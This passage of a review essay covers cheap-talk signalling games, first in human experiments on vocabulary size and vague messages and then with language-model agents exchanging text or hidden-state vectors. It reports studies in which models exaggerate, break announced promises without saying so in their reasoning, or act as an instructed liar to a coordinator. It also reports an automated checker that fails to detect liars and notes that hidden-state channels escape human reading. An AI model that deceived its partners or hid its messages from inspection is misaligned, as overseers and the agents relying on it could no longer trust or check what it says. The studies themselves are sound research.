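In the small game, a level-2 sender always sends a 3 and so reveals nothing. In the large game, a level-2 sender's messages still distinguish the two lowest states from the rest, because the sender can exaggerate further before reaching the highest message. The students played closer to equilibrium in the small game, where the share of level-1 senders was 25 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the large game, and the share of level-2 senders was higher. In both games, 12 to 14 per cent of senders were honest.

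Hsieh and Wang reduced the number of states along with the number of messages, so this effect may not be due to the shorter vocabulary. The students also played the small game second, when they had more experience. At a bias of 1, the equilibrium in the small game is babbling, so playing closer to it means conveying less, as the agents with symbols did on the circle at 120°.

People may also dislike lying. Blume, Lai and Lim report that Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) filmed senders' eyes and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt or just mental effort. Neither would affect a table-based learner or a neural network trained only on its own reward, so the honesty of human senders is a poor guide to how artificial ones will behave.

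### Symbols with no prior meaning

A few experiments remove language, which brings people closer to the position of untrained agents. Blume, Lai and Lim describe one from 1998 by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle. Six senders and six receivers, who shared a goal, had only the messages A and B to distinguish two states. They succeeded 48 per cent of the time in the first round, no better than chance, and 95 per cent by the twentieth. After each round everyone saw which messages all the senders had sent in which states, which is help that artificial agents seldom get.

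The closest human parallel to changing |V| is Blume, DeJong and Sprinkle (2008), in *The Effect of Message Space Size on Learning and Outcomes*. The sender's and receiver's interests partly conflicted, there were three states, and the messages again had no meaning at first. The researchers gave different groups two, three or four messages:

| Messages | Most common outcome | Other play |
|---|---|---|
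| 2 | Partial pooling: two states share a message | Very little play outside equilibrium |
| 3 | Full separation: each state has its own message | Much partial pooling, and the most play outside equilibrium |
| 4 | Full separation | More partial pooling than with three messages, but less play outside equilibrium |

With only two messages, full separation was impossible, so the sender could not reveal everything. A third message made full separation possible. Adding a fourth made partial pooling more common again, but learning was slow and incomplete with either three or four messages.

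Once receivers had learned the code, full separation could only help them. Whether it helps senders depends on whether they want to be identified. In one game from a related study, *Evolution of communication with partial common interest* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 2001), full separation was better for senders in two of the three states but not in the third. In such a game, a longer vocabulary helps the receiver and some senders but hurts the others.

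The 1998 study also included games in which senders preferred not to be identified, like Sally when only she knew which of two tasks was worth doing. These senders were less likely to reveal the state, but in some groups they still did so by the last round. If they would have earned more by staying silent, as Sally would have, they were manipulated through a small set of symbols. Blume, Lai and Lim suspect that senders in such games would keep their secret more often if one message meant "I won't tell".

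However, receivers do not always use what they learn for their own benefit. In the 2001 study, some messages read as recommendations of an action. A recommendation sometimes revealed the state, and the receiver could then have earned more by choosing a different action. Many receivers still kept following the advice, which Blume, DeJong and colleagues call "sucker behavior". In one game, senders in one state got their favourite action every time in the last five of forty rounds, although that action was not part of any equilibrium. By contrast, the continuous receiver on the circle used everything it learned for its own benefit.

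### Adding vague words and taking words away

When every available message is precise, a sender with something to hide has to either lie or reveal it. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment in which Wood tested the effect of adding vaguer messages. The state is a number from 1 to 5, and the sender wants the action to be two higher than the receiver does, so in equilibrium the messages convey no information. In one version the sender can only name a single number, and in the other the sender can also choose one of three ranges, such as "1, 2 or 3".

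Senders used the ranges in 45 per cent of their messages. They claimed the highest state 34 per cent of the time, down from 51 per cent when they could send only precise messages. The ranges were true 57 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for messages in the precise-only version. That difference is weak evidence about honesty, because if senders picked at random, a range covering three of the five states would be true 60 per cent of the time and a single number 20 per cent.

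When senders could use ranges as well as precise messages, those in low states often chose a range instead of an outright lie, so a precise claim that the state was high became more reliable. Receivers hardly changed their responses to most precise messages, although their average action after one of them rose from 3.47 to 3.79. The longer vocabulary carried more information overall. But receivers chose actions that were too high on average with either vocabulary, which favours the sender, so the extra messages did not stop them from trusting too much.

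Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) found a similar pattern among leaders who knew the value of a shared project. When leaders could send only precise messages, they often described a middling project as excellent. When they could also send vague messages, they used those for middling projects instead. A careful follower could have worked out the truth from the vagueness, but most did not. Blume, Lai and Lim note that this failure kept the pattern stable.

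Vague words can also help a sender exploit naive receivers, as Deversi and colleagues found in a game that forbids false statements. Less information got through there than when every message had to be precise. So whether a short list of precise symbols protects the receiver seems to depend partly on whether the sender can lie. With cheap talk, where senders can lie without penalty, the evidence favours the richer vocabulary.

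Removing words can help when the remaining ones concern only matters on which the players agree. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015), the state has two parts, one either left or right and the other either up or down. Two senders know both parts and advise one receiver. Each sender's favourite action differs from the receiver's, but the first sender shares the receiver's preference between left and right, provided the second reports truthfully on up and down. Likewise, the second sender shares the receiver's preference between up and down, provided the first reports truthfully on left and right.

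In one version, each sender could recommend any of the four combinations. In another, the first sender could say only "left" or "right" and the second only "up" or "down", so their recommendations could not contradict each other. The shorter vocabularies made full honesty much more common, and receivers almost always followed the advice. In an example from Lai and colleagues, full honesty leads in every state to each sender's second-favourite of the four actions, so it need not leave any player badly off.

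This is good evidence that a designer can improve communication by limiting what agents can talk about, but the designer has to know where the agents' interests coincide. Two arbitrary symbols would not have the same effect, because the first sender could use them to report on up and down.

### A slider and a text box

*Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) compares free text with a slider, which is the nearest thing to a continuous message in a game with one sender. The state is a whole number from −100 to 100, and the receiver picks an action from the same range. The sender wants an action either 80 or 40 higher than the one the receiver wants. Some senders set the slider to any of the 201 numbers, while others typed whatever they liked.

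Minozzi and Woon suspected that numeric messages were one cause of overcommunication. In a partition equilibrium, the sender makes a vague claim, such as "above −80", which is awkward to express with a single number. They therefore expected people with a text box to play closer to equilibrium. Instead, the correlation between the state and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text, compared with 0.47 with the slider.

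Senders seldom took the chance to be vague. About 72 per cent of typed messages were precise and only 4 per cent gave a range. Loose phrases such as "a medium positive number" appeared in 13 per cent, and 11 per cent were irrelevant, such as "Rainy days are not fun." Some senders appealed to honesty or proposed splitting the difference.

The precise claims in typed messages were also more accurate than the slider settings. With the larger conflict, a state ten points higher raised the typed number by 6.3 on average but the slider setting by only 1.6. With the smaller conflict, the figures were 8.7 and 6.3. This comparison slightly favors typed messages, because senders with a text box did not have to give a number.

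Text also made more of the outcomes efficient. With the larger conflict, the share of actions that fell between the two players' ideal points rose from about 45 to 62 per cent. The next table compares the players' estimated earnings with what they would have earned on average if the receiver had ignored every message and chosen 0:

| Conflict | Player | Messages ignored | Slider | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
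| 80 | Sender | $11.90 | $11.83 | $12.99 |
| 80 | Receiver | $13.49 | $13.50 | $13.64 |
| 40 | Sender | $13.09 | $13.57 | $13.95 |
| 40 | Receiver | $13.49 | $14.15 | $14.52 |

When the conflict was smaller, both players gained from either kind of message. When it was larger, both earned almost exactly the same with the slider as with no messages. Text earned senders over a dollar more than no messages in that case, but receivers gained only about 15 cents, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Text therefore mostly benefited senders, but on average it did not manipulate receivers in the strict sense.

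These figures come from only 74 people in six sessions, three for each kind of message, so differences between groups could explain some of the effect. Everyone also played the larger conflict first. More importantly, the comparison does not isolate continuity, because the text box changed the richness of the language far more than its discreteness. The slider's 201 positions are technically finite, though neighbouring positions are close in meaning. Typed text also consists of discrete characters, but it can express promises, appeals and jokes.

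Senders chose among five numbers in Cai and Wang's experiment and set a slider in Minozzi and Woon's. Cai and Wang's largest bias was half the range of states, and Minozzi and Woon's larger conflict was two-fifths of the range, so at these levels babbling is the only equilibrium in both games. Receivers of the five numbers did worse than if they had ignored them, while receivers of slider settings did no worse than if they had ignored those. The comparison doesn't support the idea that a smaller set of messages protects receivers, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the payoffs, participants and number of rounds also differed.

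Other experiments with many possible messages have used two senders. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), the senders' biases were private, and their exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down. The state lay between −100 and 100, but messages could run from −150 to 150, so senders could report values outside the possible range. Vespa and Wilson (2016) used circles, as Noukhovitch and colleagues did, with 360 possible angles for each part of the state. When the senders' interests did not line up neatly with the two parts, they exaggerated in the direction they preferred. Neither experiment included a version with only a few symbols, so the exaggeration could be due to the conflict of interest, the second sender or, in the first experiment, the wider range of messages.

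## Language-model agents: messages in text and messages in hidden states

Most agents built on language models communicate in text, which is a discrete channel because each message is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. Some newer systems instead send hidden states, the vectors of real numbers that a model computes as it generates text. Their designers face the same choice between symbols and real numbers that Noukhovitch and colleagues studied in small networks.

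Unlike those networks, language models do not have to invent a code, so a sender can lie from its first message, as human participants can.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of hidden-state communication, describes text as a "language bottleneck". The sender turns its internal state into tokens and the receiver turns the tokens back into vectors, so the receiver doesn't get any information the tokens left out.

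### How much each channel carries

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, calculate the most information a 64-token message can carry. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so the message carries at most about 1,100 bits.

Their own system instead sends 64 hidden states, one for each of the last 64 tokens the sender wrote. The receiver cannot use them directly because it takes token embeddings as input, which lie in a different region and are much smaller in magnitude. The system rotates the hidden states to line up with the embeddings of the same tokens, rescales them, and moves each one 30 per cent of the way towards the nearest token embedding. It then places them in front of the receiver's prompt.

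The limit of 1,100 bits does not apply to these vectors. In Qwen3-4B, one of the models tested, each vector has 2,560 entries, so the 64 vectors take up about 2.6 million bits of storage at 16 bits per entry. Peng and colleagues point out that the usable capacity depends on numerical precision and on what the receiver can interpret.

When copies of Qwen3-4B worked towards a shared goal, sending hidden states instead of text raised their average score on five benchmarks from 78.9 to 82.4. Sending random vectors lowered it to 48.8, but this may only show that noise does harm. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) warns that a better overall score does not show whether the receiver used the content of a particular message, so much of the extra capacity may be wasted.

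Deception is possible with far fewer than 1,100 bits. Sally's false claim of high ability needs only one bit, and so does manipulation on the circle at b = 120°. Text also allows small exaggerations. A sender that wants to report 0.40 as 0.41 can write "0.41", so the original argument for symbols, that the smallest available lie may be too big, does not apply.

### Language models as biased senders

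*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no other study of this kind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, sent 39,569 messages. Each model received the true state, its bias and the payoff rule, and could write any message.

The models typically reported the true state plus their bias, rather than grouping the states into intervals or staying vague. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

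The next table compares their behaviour with the most informative equilibrium. An information score of 0 means babbling, and a score of 1 means revealing which twentieth of the range contains the truth. The scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often did not follow the required format.

| Bias b | Information, equilibrium | Information, models | Sender's loss, equilibrium | Sender's median loss, models |
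|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

Neither agent exploited the other. The receiver worked out how much the sender usually exaggerated and subtracted that amount, so it lost almost nothing. The sender lost roughly b², far less than it would have lost if the receiver had ignored its messages.

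However, the test could hardly have produced manipulation. Even a receiver that treated every number as accurate would have lost only about b², or 0.0144 at the largest bias, compared with 0.0833 from ignoring the messages. The receiver was also a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, and no one has tested whether a language model in its place would correct for the exaggeration.

The results also do not show that the models are committed to honesty. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning never stated a correct one. The hint usually increased the sender's own loss, because this receiver could undo an exaggeration but could not recover details the sender had left out. The sender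 therefore did better by being open, and the models might behave differently where vagueness would lower their loss.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) measures how much a language-model sender gains by choosing what to reveal, but the sender's gain alone does not show whether the receiver lost.

### Messages before repeated games

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether messages make agents' behaviour steadier. They used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, ranging from the prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting, to Harmony, where cooperating is always better. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round.

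Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. With messages, agents were significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five.

Much of this average comes from odd behaviour without messages, when 92 per cent of Qwen agents and 83 per cent of Granite agents switched after every round. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon.

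The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions with the latest message deleted or replaced. Compared with no message, the partner's real message reduced expected switching in Qwen by 12.9 points, and an irrelevant text beginning "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4. When the same text appeared to come from the partner, switching rose by 8.2 points. In Falcon, the irrelevant text had about the same effect as the real message.

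Average payoffs rose in every game, and rounds in which the two agents chose different actions became rarer:

| Game | Average payoff, no messages | Average payoff, messages | Different actions, no messages | Different actions, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.34 | 2.74 | 33% | 20% |
| Snowdrift | 2.25 | 2.81 | 27% | 18% |
| Stag Hunt | 3.38 | 4.37 | 30% | 13% |
| Harmony | 3.40 | 4.43 | 26% | 13% |

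These figures suggest that talk mostly helped both agents, but they do not rule out exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets nothing while the defector gets 5. If the two swap roles every round, each averages 2.5. Once messages make behaviour steadier, the same agent may lose every time. One-sided rounds could therefore become rarer while particular agents lose a larger share of those that remain. Checking this would require comparing each agent's total over the ten rounds with its total in play without messages.

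### Messages made only of numbers

In one condition of *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), agents could send no words, only ten numbers of up to three digits with no agreed meaning. The study covered 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, in the same four types of game. Each agent was prompted to be either cooperative or selfish.

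The agents mostly repeated numbers from the payoff table. In Snowdrift, the payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. GPT-4o's cooperative agent often sent ten 3s, and its selfish partner often sent ten 5s.

Buscemi and colleagues tested whether receivers responded to messages by checking whether an agent's action depended on the most common number in the message it received. In single-round games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 tests. They found one in 23 of 57 tests when they asked the agents for random numbers instead, and in 0 of 53 when a computer program supplied truly random numbers. Chance alone would produce about three significant links in each group.

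The evidence of influence is strong, but the counts may overstate how much influence there was. The second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own, so the first agent's action may follow from its own numbers, which also shaped the reply, rather than from the reply itself. Lowe and colleagues found a similar problem with speaker consistency. The control with outside numbers cannot detect this problem, because neither agent's message affects those numbers.

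Influence alone does not establish exploitation, and the study did not compare each agent's payoffs with and without messages. One result even suggests that messages reduced exploitation. When a cooperative GPT-4o agent met a selfish one in a single prisoner's dilemma, the average rate of cooperation was 49 per cent without messages and 34 per cent with numerical messages. If the selfish agent always defected, the cooperative one cooperated in 98 per cent of games without messages and 68 per cent with them. The cooperative agent's average penalty would then have fallen from 4.96 to 4.36, while the selfish agent's would have risen from 0.06 to 0.96.

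In individual games, an elaborate exchange can still end in defection. In one prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent sent the Fibonacci sequence from 1 to 55 and cooperated, but the selfish agent continued the sequence to 144 and defected.

### Text and hidden states when one agent lies

The search found no payoff game that compares messages in text with messages in hidden states between agents whose goals conflict. The nearest comparison is in *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), a computer security study. Several copies of Qwen3-4B, called specialists, each hold part of the evidence needed to answer a question, and a coordinator combines what they send. In one test, the researchers told one specialist to support a particular wrong answer.

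With hidden states, the coordinator got 21 of 65 questions right when all the specialists were honest. When one lied, it got 15 right and gave the liar's preferred answer to 27. With text, it got 15 right without a liar and 21 with one. Since a lie is unlikely to have helped, differences of this size probably reflect noise or changes in the prompts. Brito and Baquero found that the drop with hidden states was not statistically clear.

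The specialists got 12 answers right by voting without exchanging anything. The coordinator did slightly better than that even with a liar, so by this rough baseline, listening did not leave it worse off. The liar was following an instruction and had no payoff, so the test provides little evidence about agents that learn to exploit each other.

### Readability and protection

The clearest advantage of text is that people can read it. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) acknowledges this but replaces text with hidden states to make communication faster and more expressive. In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist also writes a short statement that people can inspect, but the coordinator relies on the hidden states. Tampering with the hidden states could ruin the answers while the statements still looked plausible.

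But an outsider's ability to read a message does not by itself protect the agent that receives it. Brito and Baquero also had an automated checker read the specialists' statements and reject those it distrusted. When one specialist in each group was lying, the checker did little better than chance, rejecting 33 of the 65 liars and 89 of the 188 honest specialists. The coordinator then got 13 questions right, two fewer than without the checker.

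Plain promises are also unreliable. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models publicly announce what they would do in a game and then choose their action privately. In some games, the models could announce only one of two actions. They broke their word in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually when doing so benefited them, and in most of these cases their written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking it.

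That figure does not measure how often agents were exploited. The researchers had assigned the promises, some of the broken ones harmed nobody, and each model played alone against stated announcements, so no other agent suffered. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a narrower test, counting a misleading announcement as deception only if the sender had something to gain from it. Even this does not establish that the receiver lost. But Shi and colleagues show that a receiver can understand a message perfectly and still be wrong to rely on it.

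Readable messages can help the receiver indirectly if someone checks them against the facts and then warns the receiver or penalises the sender. Readability does not help a sender that reveals too much, like the one on the circle.

Discrete messages are not always readable, either. Buscemi and colleagues found 18 Stag Hunt games in which GPT-4o's cooperative agent sent ten 4s and its partner sent ten 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine games and defected in nine, so an observer who saw every symbol still could not have predicted what it would do. Statistical checks can show that such messages are not random, but they cannot show what the messages mean.

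Hidden states are partly readable. Peng and colleagues asked a receiving model to restate a medical plan from the vectors alone, and it recovered symptoms that did not appear in the last 16 tokens of the text. But relying on such a translation requires trusting the model that produces it.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues nearly published a false result because their program for interpreting messages treated "Interval 7" as the number 7. The program therefore classified GPT-5.5 as a sender that distinguished only two intervals, when 80 per cent of the model's messages contained the exact seven-interval equilibrium. They found the mistake by reading the messages, which they could not have done if the model had sent hidden states.
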